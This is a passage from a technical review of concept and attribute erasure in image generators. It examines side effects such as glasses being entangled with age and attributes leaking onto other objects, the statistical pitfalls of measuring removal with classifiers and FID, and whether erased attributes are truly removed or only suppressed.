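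Moon and colleagues attribute the extra changes to age, since people with glasses in the training photographs are more likely to be elderly. That fits how the method finds its direction, but participants reported only how many features had changed, so their answers can't confirm it. Age may not explain all the changes. The pairs were random, so about eight in ten probably showed no glasses originally, and the method should have left those faces unchanged. Participants still reported other changes in more than half of all pairs. Some may have come from the extra training or from faces that the threshold misclassified. Participants may have imagined others, and the study had no pairs of identical images to show how often that happens.

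### Smiles, make-up and dark hair

Mandal and Gottwald saw similar effects when they applied UNO to their small face VAE. About 29% of the original model's faces were male. After they removed "male", the faces had broader smiles and more eye make-up. They attribute the smiles to women's known habit of smiling more than men in photographs. Faces with few male features hardly changed, but some faces that were already female became more feminine.

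Part of this effect would occur even if the removal were perfect. Suppose 55% of the women in a dataset smile and 40% of the men. If 29% of the faces are men, about 51% of all faces smile, and without the men, 55% do. A rise beyond 55% would mean that the model had also changed how women look, as the more feminine faces suggest. Mandal and Gottwald show pairs of pictures but don't count smiles, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from removing men and how much from changing women.

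Removing glasses had a different side effect. When the original face had dark, opaque glasses, the new one sometimes had dark skin around the eyes. This didn't happen with transparent glasses. Mandal and Gottwald suspect that the model, which works at 64 × 64 pixels, had partly confused dark lenses with dark skin, and that a larger model might distinguish them.

When they removed men with black or brown hair, the model kept the hair and changed the sex, as described earlier. This may look like a mistake, but the instruction allowed it. Removing a combination only requires that its parts stop occurring together. Deleting the combination from the training data might have much the same effect, as these invented counts for 1,000 faces show:

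| | Dark hair | Other hair |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 (deleted) | 90 |
| Women | 350 | 360 |

Only 90 of the 800 remaining faces are men, so a retraining baseline would cut the share of men from 29% to 11%, while the share of faces with dark hair would fall only from 55% to 44%. A developer who wants to keep the men but change their hair colour has to specify this, for instance by supplying men with other hair colours as replacements. Counting the remaining dark-haired men won't show whether the model removed the men or changed their hair colour, since either change brings the count to zero.

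### Attributes that move to the wrong object

A prompt for a text-to-image model can describe several objects, and erasing a concept can cause the model to apply a description to the wrong object. This is called attribute leakage. For example, removing a blue car from an image may turn a dog in the same image blue.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a large test for such effects in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They described 79 everyday objects using up to three attributes: size (small, medium, large), colour (red, green, blue) and material (wooden, rubber, metallic). Including the prompt with no attributes, this gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with copies altered by each of six erasure methods, then repeated most tests on versions 1.5 and 2.1.

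The leakage test used prompts that name the erased object with an attribute and a second object without one, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". It then used CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures to check the images for a wooden bench and a wooden bird. The table gives the CLIP results.

| Method | Erased object appears with its attribute | Second object has that attribute |
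|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 35% |
| UCE | 32% | 52% |
| RECE | 24% | 57% |
| MACE | 29% | 59% |
| AdvUnlearn | 28% | 60% |
| ESD | 33% | 61% |
| SPM | 33% | 61% |

Leakage rose by 17 to 26 percentage points. Saha and colleagues also mapped where in the picture the model's attention for each word fell. After they erased "bench", the attention for "wooden" moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. When they tried to erase "couch", the model still drew the couch with every method, but the attention for "large" moved to a donut elsewhere in the picture.

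These figures probably overstate the damage. Size words leaked most, and a donut may look large because it fills more of the picture once the couch is gone. The scores are also shares of all images, including those without the second object. In a separate test described below, the original model drew both objects in only 35% of two-object prompts. If erasing the bench makes the bird appear more often, the number of wooden birds can rise even if each bird is no more likely to be wooden than before.

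Erasing one thing also damaged similar things. After "cup" was removed, CLIP recognised a wine glass in only 41% to 47% of the images that should have shown one, compared with 91% before. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) had already found that erasure methods fail to preserve the quality of concepts outside the target. In example images from Saha and colleagues, none of the methods could still draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was removed, or a green handbag after "green broccoli" was removed. Removing "blue eyes" might therefore affect blue clothing or eyes of other colours, though this study did not test that.

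The same erasures were also too narrow. After "bird" was removed, the prompt "red bird" still worked, and after "vehicle" was removed, the generator could still produce bicycles. For eight of the eleven categories, prompts for members of an erased category still produced them in more than 80% of images. Removing all 63 described versions of an object one after another worked better than removing them all at once.

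### Losing concepts that belong to the same scene

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied harmless things that often appear alongside a target, such as people with nudity, stars with Van Gogh's style, and fresh water with tench, a fish. They generated images from prompts for the harmless concept and used CLIP to compare each image with that concept and 80 unrelated object names. Their score is the share of images that matched the harmless concept best.

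| Method | People, after removing nudity | Stars, after removing Van Gogh | Fresh water, after removing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

ReCARE is the paper's own method, and STEREO is an earlier one that searches for other ways of producing the target and removes those too. The damage depends on the target as well as the method. When MACE removed nudity, the score for people was 0.95, but when it removed Van Gogh, the score for stars fell to 0.05.

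The scores agreed well with human counts (a correlation of 0.905), but they depend on CLIP more than Kim and colleagues acknowledge. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test for people with SigLIP, another model that compares images with text, the order of the methods changed, although they reported that it stayed the same. AdvUnlearn had the second-lowest score with CLIP but the highest with SigLIP, at 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the original model. Unless the 0.80 is a misprint, the low scores for AdvUnlearn are weak evidence.

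Some damage affects prompts unrelated to the target. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of them in two versions. Some prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", required the model to give each object the right colour. Others tested counting and the position of objects. The table shows how much nudity each method removed and how far each of the other scores moved from the original model's.

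| Method | Nudity removed | Colours | Counting | Position in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.5% | −2% | +1% | −31% |
| UCE | 93.5% | −2% | −4% | −22% |
| SPM | 59% | −3% | 0% | +7% |
| ESD | 93% | −27% | −10% | −26% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −26% | −20% | −53% |
| SalUn | 100% | −66% | −51% | −76% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between strong removal and these other abilities. Their figures only partly support this. ACE removed almost all the nudity and left colours and counting nearly unchanged, while MACE removed less and did much more damage. The position score was also only 0.117 to begin with, so its losses look larger as percentages than they would in practice.

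The colour results are the most relevant to attribute removal, because a model that confuses a green banana with a green dog may also give a woman's eyes the colour of her scarf. FID, a general measure of image quality, can miss this. ESD's colour score fell by 27%, while its FID only rose from 17.87 to 17.96.

### Why some attributes can't be fully separated

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of the problem is mathematical. The paper studies embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an image-recognition model computes from a picture. A hospital might erase a private attribute from embeddings of chest X-rays before sharing them so that others can detect a disease. A standard tool, LEACE, erases an attribute by making the average embedding the same for images with and without it.

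The difficulty arises when the private attribute is associated with the one that should remain. In the invented table of faces, 80% of people with glasses are old, compared with 20% of the others, so the association β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose an eraser makes the two groups have the same average on every score, but old and young people still differ by an amount d on an age score. If d is the same with and without glasses, then

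m₁ − m₀ = −βd

where m₁ is the average age score of young people with glasses and m₀ is that of young people without them. With β = 0.6 and d = 1, young people who wore glasses must end up 0.6 below the other young people. The earlier subtraction had exactly this result when it moved a young person with glasses to −0.6.

The alternative is to compare people of the same age. Old people with and without glasses differ by (1, 0), and so do young people, so removing (1, 0) doesn't change age. But the people who originally had glasses are still older on average than everyone else. As He and colleagues prove, whenever two attributes are associated, no eraser can make the averages equal both overall and within each age group without losing the straight-line signal for age.

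They tested this on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with embeddings from four models. LEACE made it slightly harder for a simple linear classifier to recognise the attribute that should have stayed. The conflict described above accounted for most of this loss, and it was about three times as large in the most strongly associated third of the pairs as on average. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, which compares images within each group, removed about two thirds of that loss for the strongly associated pairs. Most pairs were only weakly associated, and the improvement across all 85 did not pass the paper's statistical test.

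These experiments didn't use a generator, so they don't show whether removing glasses makes generated faces look younger. The proof concerns averages of lists of numbers, so it should also apply to a GAN's latent vectors when straight-line scores can measure both attributes. The measured losses don't carry over in the same way, because they describe how well a classifier performs on embeddings, not how a face looks. He and colleagues use "leakage" to mean that someone can still infer the erased attribute from the embedding, whereas Saha and colleagues use it to mean that an attribute appears on the wrong object.

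### Proposed remedies

For a latent direction, the simplest remedy is to sort the marked faces by age, find the difference between faces with and without glasses in each age group, and average the results. In the invented example, this gives (1, 0), which has no age component. Pairs of images showing the same person with and without glasses would also work, if the editing tool that made them didn't change the person's age. Moon and colleagues suggest more sophisticated algorithms for separating attributes but leave them for future work.

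Developers can only compare like with like if they know which other attribute to control for and have enough unusual examples. Judging by the 19% they found later, participants in the user study would have marked roughly 96 faces with glasses among their 500. If 80% of those people were old, only about 19 young people with glasses would remain, few enough for chance differences to matter. In each part of their test data, He and colleagues required at least 100 images of every combination of two attributes. Of the 100 pairs of CelebA attributes they chose, 15 did not meet this requirement.

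Text-to-image methods can protect a list of related concepts, and ReCARE builds its list automatically. It uses CLIP to find the words that best fit a set of target images, then groups the most frequent ones by similarity. It discards the group closest to the target, which for nudity includes "naked", and the group furthest away, which is usually irrelevant. After further filtering, it trains the model to keep its old predictions for the remaining words and to move its prediction for the target towards them. The whole process takes about 30 minutes. When nudity was removed, the score for people was 0.94 with the filtering and 0.88 without it.

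Kim and colleagues did not test facial attributes, where the filter could cause problems. For "blue eyes", the closest group might well include "eyes" and "green", which the model needs to keep. A developer would probably have to add such words by hand.

A protected list alone doesn't keep each attribute on its own object. Dai and colleagues argue that an erasure also needs to control how the remaining attributes attach to objects, so their method pairs each colour word with its noun. This directly addresses the wooden bird example, but it can't correct a link between glasses and age that the model learned from its training images.

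### When the correlation is real

Glasses and age are also linked outside the training data, because eyesight tends to decline with age. Deleting every face with glasses from the invented table lowers the share of old people from 26% to 20%. A baseline model retrained on the remaining faces would therefore generate fewer old people, just as deleting the blue-eyed students from the Delaware survey removed most of the blond students.

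This makes the baseline a poor way to detect entanglement. In the example, the average age number is 0.26 before removal and 0.20 in the baseline. Subtracting the entangled direction, (1, 0.6), from every face with glasses also gives 0.20, even though it makes those people younger. Subtracting the clean direction, (1, 0), removes only the glasses and leaves the average at 0.26, so it appears to have failed when compared with the baseline. The entangled edit matches the baseline exactly because subtracting the difference between two group averages always moves one average onto the other.

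If the goal is to keep everything else as it was, it is better to compare faces made from the same latent vector, as the user study did. An old man should still be an old man without his glasses. If the goal is for the model to behave as though it had never seen glasses, the generated faces should be younger on average, but only because the model generates fewer old people, not because it makes individual old people look younger.

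Some attributes are so closely linked that it makes little sense to remove one and keep the other. Removing "male" from a face generator will also remove most beards, because the training photographs contain hardly any women with beards. Comparisons within groups cannot separate the two attributes when one of their four combinations is almost empty. The retraining baseline is then the more sensible standard, and a fall in beards is part of what the developer asked for.

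## How is a removal measured?

Most studies of removal report the target ratio, which measures how often the attribute still appears, and FID, which measures image quality, but both miss a lot. Direct evidence about measurement exists for one attribute, glasses, while the large benchmarks cover objects, artistic styles, people, cartoon characters, logos and unsafe content.

### Counting what remains

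Moon and colleagues calculated each target ratio from 10,000 randomly generated images, so the 0.42% they reported for fringes after unlearning corresponds to 42 faces. Another 10,000 faces from the same model would give a slightly different count. The 95% interval for 42 in 10,000 runs from about 0.3% to 0.6%.

The retraining baseline produced 49 fringes, seven more than the unlearned model, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. A test would need about 145,000 images from each model to have a four-in-five chance of telling true rates of 0.42% and 0.49% apart. Chance can't explain the result for beards in VDVAE, where the unlearned model produced 241 and the baseline produced 109.

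A count of zero is easy to mistake for a complete removal. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no hits in n images is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attribute appears in a fraction p of a generator's images, the chance of finding it in none of n images falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none in 128 images is therefore still consistent with a true rate of about 2.3%. At StyleGAN's original rate for hats, 2.10%, a batch of 128 would contain no hats about 7% of the time. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images, none with the attribute.

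Even if the true rate of the removed attribute is zero, that rate doesn't show what replaced it. In the example of the Delaware students, deleting the blue-eyed people gave 58% brown eyes, while recolouring their eyes by hair colour gave 53%. Telling those results apart would require recording the eye colour of roughly 800 faces.

The ratio also counts a spoiled picture as a success. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues), a benchmark of painting styles and objects, counts a removal as successful when a classifier no longer assigns the image to the target. After ESD removed an object, the pictures often contained nothing identifiable and looked like waves or foliage, so the classifier tended to label them "Sea" or "Trees". This raised ESD's score for most targets but lowered it for removing the sea, because a spoiled picture still looked like water.

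### When the classifier is wrong

A classifier misses some fringes and reports others that aren't there. The second kind of error matters more as the attribute becomes rare, because nearly every face then offers a chance of a false detection. If the classifier's error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

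If a classifier detects 90% of fringes and wrongly reports one on 2% of other faces, a measured rate of 6.74% corresponds to a true rate of (6.74 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 5.4%. False detections alone would produce a measured rate of 2%, so that result is no evidence that any fringes remain. If the classifier wrongly reported a fringe on only 0.5% of other faces, the same 2% would mean that about 1.7% of faces still had one.

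Published results can fall below the detector's false-positive rate. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the fringe study, used InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, to detect artistic styles. In a separate test on five art movements, InternVL detected the right style in 82.5% of images and wrongly reported a style in 4.7%. After the erasure method RECELER removed artists' styles, InternVL found the target style in 3.8% of images. With the average error rates from the separate test, the formula gives a negative number, so the 3.8% can't be distinguished from zero. The same correction would lower ESD's 9.8% to 6.6%.

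Average error rates are a rough guide. InternVL's false-positive rate ranged from 0.2% for Renaissance pictures to 9.2% for Expressionist ones. The benchmark also targeted individual artists, not movements. A developer removing fringes would need error rates for fringes, measured on images from the same generator.

Estimating those rates accurately also requires a large sample. If the classifier makes four false detections on 200 faces without a fringe, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 5%. For a rare attribute, checking the detections by eye is often easier. A person could look through all 42 suspected fringes in a few minutes, then check a random sample of the other faces. If a sample of 1,000 contained no fringe, the classifier would probably have missed fringes on at most 0.3% of the other faces.

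The formula assumes that the classifier works equally well before and after the removal, but the remaining fringes may be the faint ones that it is most likely to miss. Suppose the true share falls from 6% to 1%, while the classifier's detection rate falls from 90% to 30%. With no false positives, the measured share drops from 5.4% to 0.3%, a 94% reduction, although the true reduction is 83%.

Some evidence suggests that altered models produce images that are harder to classify. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), another erasure benchmark, compared three classifiers with human labels for everyday objects. Its supplement scores each image by dividing the number of objects that both the person and the classifier list by the number that at least one of them lists. If a person lists a handbag and a backpack and the classifier adds a suitcase, the score is 2/3.

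| Classifier | Original model | Average of three altered models |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, trained on these objects | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes captions | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Part of this drop may come from the prompts. The original model received prompts that named the object, while the altered models also received indirect descriptions, which can produce more cluttered scenes. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to rely on a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

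### Sorting and scoring with the same classifier

Moon and colleagues' simulated tests used the same classifier to select the forget set and to produce the final count, so any kind of fringe that it misses will be absent from both.

Suppose 10% of faces have a fringe, but the classifier recognises only blunt fringes, which appear on 7% of faces. If the method cuts blunt fringes to 0.4% and leaves the other 3%, which are side-swept, unchanged, the target ratio falls by 94%. The true share of faces with a fringe falls from 10% to 3.4%, a reduction of only 66%.

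In a different experiment, Moon and colleagues searched for latent vectors that bring the fringe back. They trained a second classifier with another random seed because they thought the search might find images in which the first classifier detects a fringe that isn't there. A second classifier is a useful precaution in ordinary tests too, but if it has the same design and learns from the same labels, it will probably miss many of the same fringes.

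Human counts are a more independent check. Participants in the user study marked the glasses and counted them afterwards. The count still fell by 93%, so the shared classifier can't explain the success with glasses. There was no such check for fringes or beards.

### Comparing classifiers with people

The main automatic ways to measure a removal are to use a classifier trained on labelled examples, a model such as CLIP that matches images with captions, or a model that answers questions about a picture. The classifier needs labels for the attribute, which the CelebA face dataset provides for fringes but not for eye colour. The other two need only a caption or question that names the attribute, so they are convenient when there are no labels.

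*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) compared the last two on glasses. The paper presents a method for balancing attributes in text-to-image models so that, for example, half the people in pictures of doctors wear glasses. The researchers generated pictures of eight professions with two models, SDXL and SANA. Two people labelled 200 of the images for glasses and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that can interpret images, matched each person's labels at least 98% of the time, so the researchers used its labels as the reference for about 1,600 images from each generator.

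| Classifier | Glasses detected, SDXL | Glasses detected, SANA | False detections, SDXL | False detections, SANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48% | 79% | 4% | 4% |
| BLIP-VQA, which answers questions | 97% | 100% | 9% | 5% |

CLIP missed more than half the glasses in SDXL's images. Gaintseva and colleagues found that it tended to match images to the general caption "A photo of a person", even when the person wore glasses. They chose BLIP-VQA instead, which makes sense when about half the images should show glasses.

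BLIP-VQA's false detections are a serious problem for checking a removal. If SDXL never produced glasses again, BLIP-VQA would still report them in about 9% of images. If glasses remained in 5% of images, BLIP-VQA would report them in 13.4% and CLIP in 6.2%. CLIP comes closer only because its missed glasses and false detections nearly cancel out. Correcting either figure with the formula above gives 5%.

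The choice of classifier also changed how well EquiSteer seemed to work. Gaintseva and colleagues measured how far the share of images with glasses was from one half, averaged over the professions. On SDXL, EquiSteer reduced this gap by 33% when measured with CLIP, 69% with BLIP-VQA and 70% with GPT-4o. Their statement that BLIP-VQA matches GPT-4o to within three percentage points is true only for SDXL. On SANA, the reductions were 27%, 25% and 39%, so BLIP-VQA was no better than CLIP at measuring the effect, even though it detected more glasses.

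A classifier's accuracy on one attribute is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. CLIP agreed with GPT-4o about gender in at least 98% of images, but it labelled as white only 5% of the people in SANA's images whom GPT-4o labelled as white. The comparison did not include hair or eye colour. People often disagree about whether someone has a fringe, so a study would first need to define how much hair on the forehead counts as one.

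### What FID measures and misses

FID begins with Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. As *F?D* (2023), a study of how to evaluate generated faces, explains, FID treats the features of each group as a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions and measures the distance between the two distributions:

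FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images. Σ_r and Σ_g are tables that describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and Tr sums a table's diagonal entries. FID therefore depends on averages and variation across thousands of images, and it doesn't compare a face before removal with the same face afterwards.

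The two irises fill well under 1% of a typical portrait, and their colour is of little use to the network for telling ImageNet's categories apart. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most and found that, on average, they were outside the face. The network usually assigned the portraits to categories for accessories, such as "bow tie". A removal that turned every blue iris into a grey smudge might therefore barely change FID, while a change to hats or collars could affect it more.

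FID can also rise because a removal worked, by an amount that depends on how common the attribute was. Suppose a fringe raises one feature by 1. Removing fringes from 15% of faces lowers that feature's average by 0.15, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the first term of the formula. If a hat raises a feature by the same amount, removing hats from 2% of faces adds only 0.0004. Comparing the faces with photographs that lack the attribute avoids this penalty, but penalises the original model for still showing it.

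Another option is to measure the distance from the original model's images. Moon, Lee and colleagues report both distances for Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over all their targets, using ordinary prompts that don't mention those targets.

| Method | FID against photographs | FID against the original model's images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.20 | 0 |
| MACE | 13.31 | 4.56 |
| Concept ablation | 13.57 | 3.20 |
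| UCE | 13.78 | 3.38 |
| SLD | 16.20 | 4.48 |
| Selective Amnesia | 26.53 | 21.57 |

MACE left the distance between the model's images and photographs almost unchanged. Its images were slightly further from the original model's than those of SLD, a method that steers generation away from a prompt. MACE therefore seems to have changed the images considerably without moving them further from photographs as a group. The second column is more useful to someone who wants everything else to stay the same.

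FID can improve while a model loses abilities. In Wei and colleagues' tests, removing an artist's style with ESD improved the average FID from 111.1 to 86.4, but the share of images in which a classifier recognised other, randomly chosen styles fell from 67.5% to 31.3%. FID may have improved because the comparison images were everyday photographs, and a model that could no longer imitate painters produced pictures that looked more like photographs.

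### What the large benchmarks cover

None of the three benchmarks tests the removal of a facial attribute. Moon, Lee and colleagues test seven methods on 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. They left out objects because they considered targets such as "car" too general for realistic removal requests. Hair style and hair colour appear in their work only as details that a language model used to write varied prompts about a celebrity.

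Their benchmark is still a useful template, because it measures six aspects of a removal:

- whether the target still appears, and how good the images look
- whether the images match the rest of the prompt
- whether related concepts survive
- whether prompts in five other languages bring the target back
- whether deliberately optimised prompts bring it back
- how much time, memory and storage the method needs

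Each target has 16,000 prompts. About 10,000 are varied English prompts, 5,000 are translations, and 1,000 are optimised attacks.

Testing only with English prompts can understate how often a removed concept appears. Celebrities targeted by concept ablation still appeared in 2.2% of images from English prompts but 12.8% of images from translated ones. A test for blue eyes should therefore include prompts such as "ojos azules".

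The check on the rest of the prompt would need more adaptation. A language model lists the other physical things in the prompt, and a second model checks whether each appears in the image. For "a woman with blue eyes and a red umbrella", this would check that an umbrella appears, but might not check that it is red or that the eyes look normal.

Combining different scores can hide how well a method removes its target. UCE had the best average rank across nine measures but ranked sixth of seven at removing the target. RECELER ranked first at removal, but related concepts appeared in only 32% of the images that should have shown them, compared with 59% for the original model and 54% for UCE.

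Wei and colleagues cover more targets but test fewer methods. Their 206 targets are 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. They apply 13 measures to five methods. Adjectives appear only in prompts such as "cutecat", which test whether joining another word to the target's name makes the generator produce the target again.

The benchmark's main contribution is a set of prompts that describe a target without naming it. For a dog, one prompt describes an energetic companion with a wagging tail. The original model showed the target object in 94.3% of images when the prompt named it and in 76.8% when the prompt described it at length. After MACE removed the object, these rates fell to 1.4% and 29.5%, a reduction of 98% for names but only 62% for long descriptions.

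Some scores would be misleading without the original model's results. For long descriptions of celebrities, MACE scores 97.6% for erasure, but the unaltered model already scores 92.5% because it rarely draws the right person from a description. A test using "eyes like a summer sky" would need the same comparison, since the original model might put a sky in the background instead of making the eyes blue.

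*UnlearnCanvas* comes closest to the structure of an attribute. Its pictures show 20 objects in 60 painting styles. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on these pictures, then tested nine removal methods on it. The hardest targets are combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. After the removal, the model should still draw cats in that style and dogs in other styles, just as a model without blue eyes should still draw blue dresses and brown eyes. The table shows how often each method removed the combination and how often a classifier still recognised what should have stayed.

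| Method | Combination removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91% | 5% | 15% | 84% |
| UCE | 76% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| EDiff | 71% | 35% | 26% | 52% |
| FMN | 45% | 69% | 63% | 83% |
| SalUn | 42% | 62% | 71% | 87% |

ESD nearly always lost the style when it removed one object in that style, but it would look excellent in a test that checked only the target and unrelated images. Zhang, Fan and colleagues attribute this loss to ESD's use of a single prompt, which doesn't define where the removal should stop. These percentages may not apply to eye colour, because a style affects the whole canvas. The test design still applies, with "blue dress", "brown eyes" and "a bowl of fruit" in the last three columns.

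### Differences between prompts, seeds and training runs

The interval of 0.3% to 0.6% for fringes covers only the random variation from drawing 10,000 images from one altered model. Text-to-image results also depend on the prompts. Moon, Lee and colleagues tested the same altered models on their own prompts for unsafe content and on I2P, an older set. SLD looked far better than MACE on I2P, where it reduced unsafe images by 53% compared with MACE's 19%, but the two were about equal on the new prompts, at 48% and 47%.

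Generating many images from a few prompts doesn't show how other prompts behave. Wei and colleagues use five long descriptions per target and generate 30 images from each, 150 images in total. Suppose one description always brings the target back and the other four never do. The target ratio is then 20%, and treating the images as independent gives an interval of 14% to 27%. But only five descriptions were tested, and a result of one in five is compatible with anything from about 4% to 62% of all such descriptions bringing the target back. More random seeds would only make the measurements for these five prompts more precise.

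Pooling results across prompts can also hide large differences between them. If every librarian wears glasses and no pilot does, an equal mix of the two shows glasses in half the images. In Gaintseva and colleagues' human-labelled sample, EquiSteer appeared to worsen the balance on SANA, raising the share of images with glasses from 50% to 64%. Each figure came from only 50 images across eight professions, and the 64% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The larger sample, compared profession by profession, showed an improvement.

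For small attributes, tests with matching seeds are more informative. If the model receives the same 10,000 latent vectors before and after the removal, a researcher can count how many of the original fringes disappeared and how many new ones appeared. Suppose 650 of 674 fringes disappear and 18 appear on other faces. The target ratio would reflect only the final total of 42 fringes, while the matched test would also show that 18 of them are new.

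Results can also vary between removals, because each run may use different marked images and random latent vectors, or stop at a different point. In the user study, each of the 13 participants had a separately altered model, and their counts of remaining glasses averaged 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Chance in drawing the images would alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the glasses removals seem to have been similarly effective. With only 13 counts this small, though, moderate differences between models could go undetected.

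The results for fringes were less consistent. In Moon and colleagues' main experiment with ProgGAN, removal reduced them by 94%. In the experiment that searched for latent vectors, which used ProgGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, removal had reduced fringes from 3.54% to 0.96% before the search began, a 73% reduction. The training photographs differed, so the gap between the two results doesn't directly measure variation between runs, but it shows how much the reported reduction can depend on the setup. Repeating the removal ten times from the same model would take under two hours at the reported speed.

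## Is the attribute gone or only suppressed?

A generator that no longer produces fringes may have lost the information needed to draw them, or it may still hold that information without using it, which is called suppression. The target ratio is close to zero in both cases because it counts only what appears in the images. Two studies tested face generators for suppression, one after removing "male" and the other after removing fringes. The evidence on text-to-image models concerns objects, artistic styles and people.

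A simplified generator shows how both states can give the same images. Suppose it calculates the brightness of each pixel on the forehead as

brightness = skin − w × h

Here h comes from the earlier layers and is 1 where hair should fall and 0 elsewhere, and w is a single weight in the last layer. Unlearning could set w to zero, which hides every fringe while the earlier layers still calculate where each one would go. It could also change the earlier layers so that h is always zero. The target ratio is 0% either way. Restoring one weight in the first case brings back all the fringes in their original variety, while in the second the generator would have to relearn their shapes from pictures. Real models spread this information over many weights, so most removals probably fall between these two cases.

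### Which uses need removal

Bogen and colleagues count training data as removed only if it has had no influence on the model's weights, which requires retraining without it or using a method with an equivalent guarantee. Most unlearning methods for generative models only make certain outputs less likely, which counts as suppression. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that required a developer to remove particular images from the training data. A person's request for deletion under European data protection law may have nothing to do with what the model generates, though it is still disputed whether such requests apply to trained models at all.

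A hairstyle such as a fringe isn't personal data, so these laws rarely apply to the attribute itself. The practical reason to remove an attribute rather than suppress it is that other people may obtain the weights and train them further. Suppression may be enough for a developer who only wants portraits without glasses and keeps the model private.

Even strict removal may not keep the target out of the outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still generate him after training only on personal photographs in which he appears.

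### Retraining on a few target images

A relearning test trains the altered model briefly on a few images of the target and measures how quickly the target returns. Any generator will eventually produce beards if it trains on nothing but beards, so the test needs a comparison with a model that never learned the target. Mandal and Gottwald trained each altered model on 20 images from the forget set for 50 steps, did the same with a retraining baseline, and divided one change by the other:

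recovery = |p₅₀ − p₀| / |b₅₀ − b₀|

Here p is the share of the altered model's images in which a classifier finds the target, measured before the test (p₀) and after 50 steps (p₅₀). b is the same share for the baseline. A score of 1 means that the target returned as fast as it appeared in a model that had never seen it. A higher score suggests that some information survived the removal.

Mandal and Gottwald ran the test on their two VAEs, one with the digit 1 removed and the other with "male" removed. They measured each share on 128 generated images, so the published scores correspond to whole numbers of images, and only one set of counts fits each VAE's scores.

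| Model | Digit 1: recovery | Images gained, of 128 | Male faces: recovery | Images gained, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining baseline | 1.00 | 111 | 1.00 | 70 |
| Latent direction | 0.26 | 29 | 1.44 | 101 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 30 | 1.36 | 95 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 32 | 1.53 | 107 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 32 | 1.33 | 93 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.32 | 35 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0 | – | – |

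Male faces returned faster in every altered model than they appeared in the baseline, so Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the models still encoded the attribute. The smallest gap, 23 images, is too large to come from the random draw of 128 images alone. But each score comes from a single run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The differences between the four methods are too small to rank them.

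The digit 1 returned much more slowly in the altered models than in the baseline. The scores for gradient ascent and for alternating ascent and descent mean little, because both methods had ruined the images. The other four methods scored between 0.26 and 0.29, which Mandal and Gottwald interpret as a sign that the model had really unlearned the digit.

That conclusion is doubtful. A model with no trace of the digit should behave like the baseline and score about 1. A score of 0.27 means something slowed the relearning, which could happen whether or not any information survived. For instance, unlearning may have moved the weights to values where each training step changes the images less.

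The counts also show that the digit came back. About 11% of the real digits in the MNIST test set are 1s, and these four models gained 1s in 23% to 25% of their images. With faces, the original model's share of men was 29%, and the altered models' share rose by 73 to 84 percentage points. Fifty steps on male faces alone therefore raised the share of men far above its original level. Measuring the share after every few steps would show more clearly how soon the attribute returns.

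Mandal and Gottwald didn't run this test on the model from which they had removed glasses. They also had no baseline for their ImageNet model, because training a diffusion transformer from scratch would have cost too much. They say that ESD resisted relearning particularly well on that model, but give no figures. The two VAEs differ in size, training data and type of target, so the contrast between digits and faces can't be attributed to any one of these differences. "Male" also affects the whole face, so a smaller attribute such as eye colour might behave differently.

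### Looking for traces of the training images

Mandal and Gottwald also ran a membership inference test, which uses a model's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in its training data. Models often have a lower loss on images they were trained on. The test compared training images with validation images, which the model should not have seen, separately for the retained and forgotten classes. The AUC here is the probability that a random training image has a lower loss than a random validation image.

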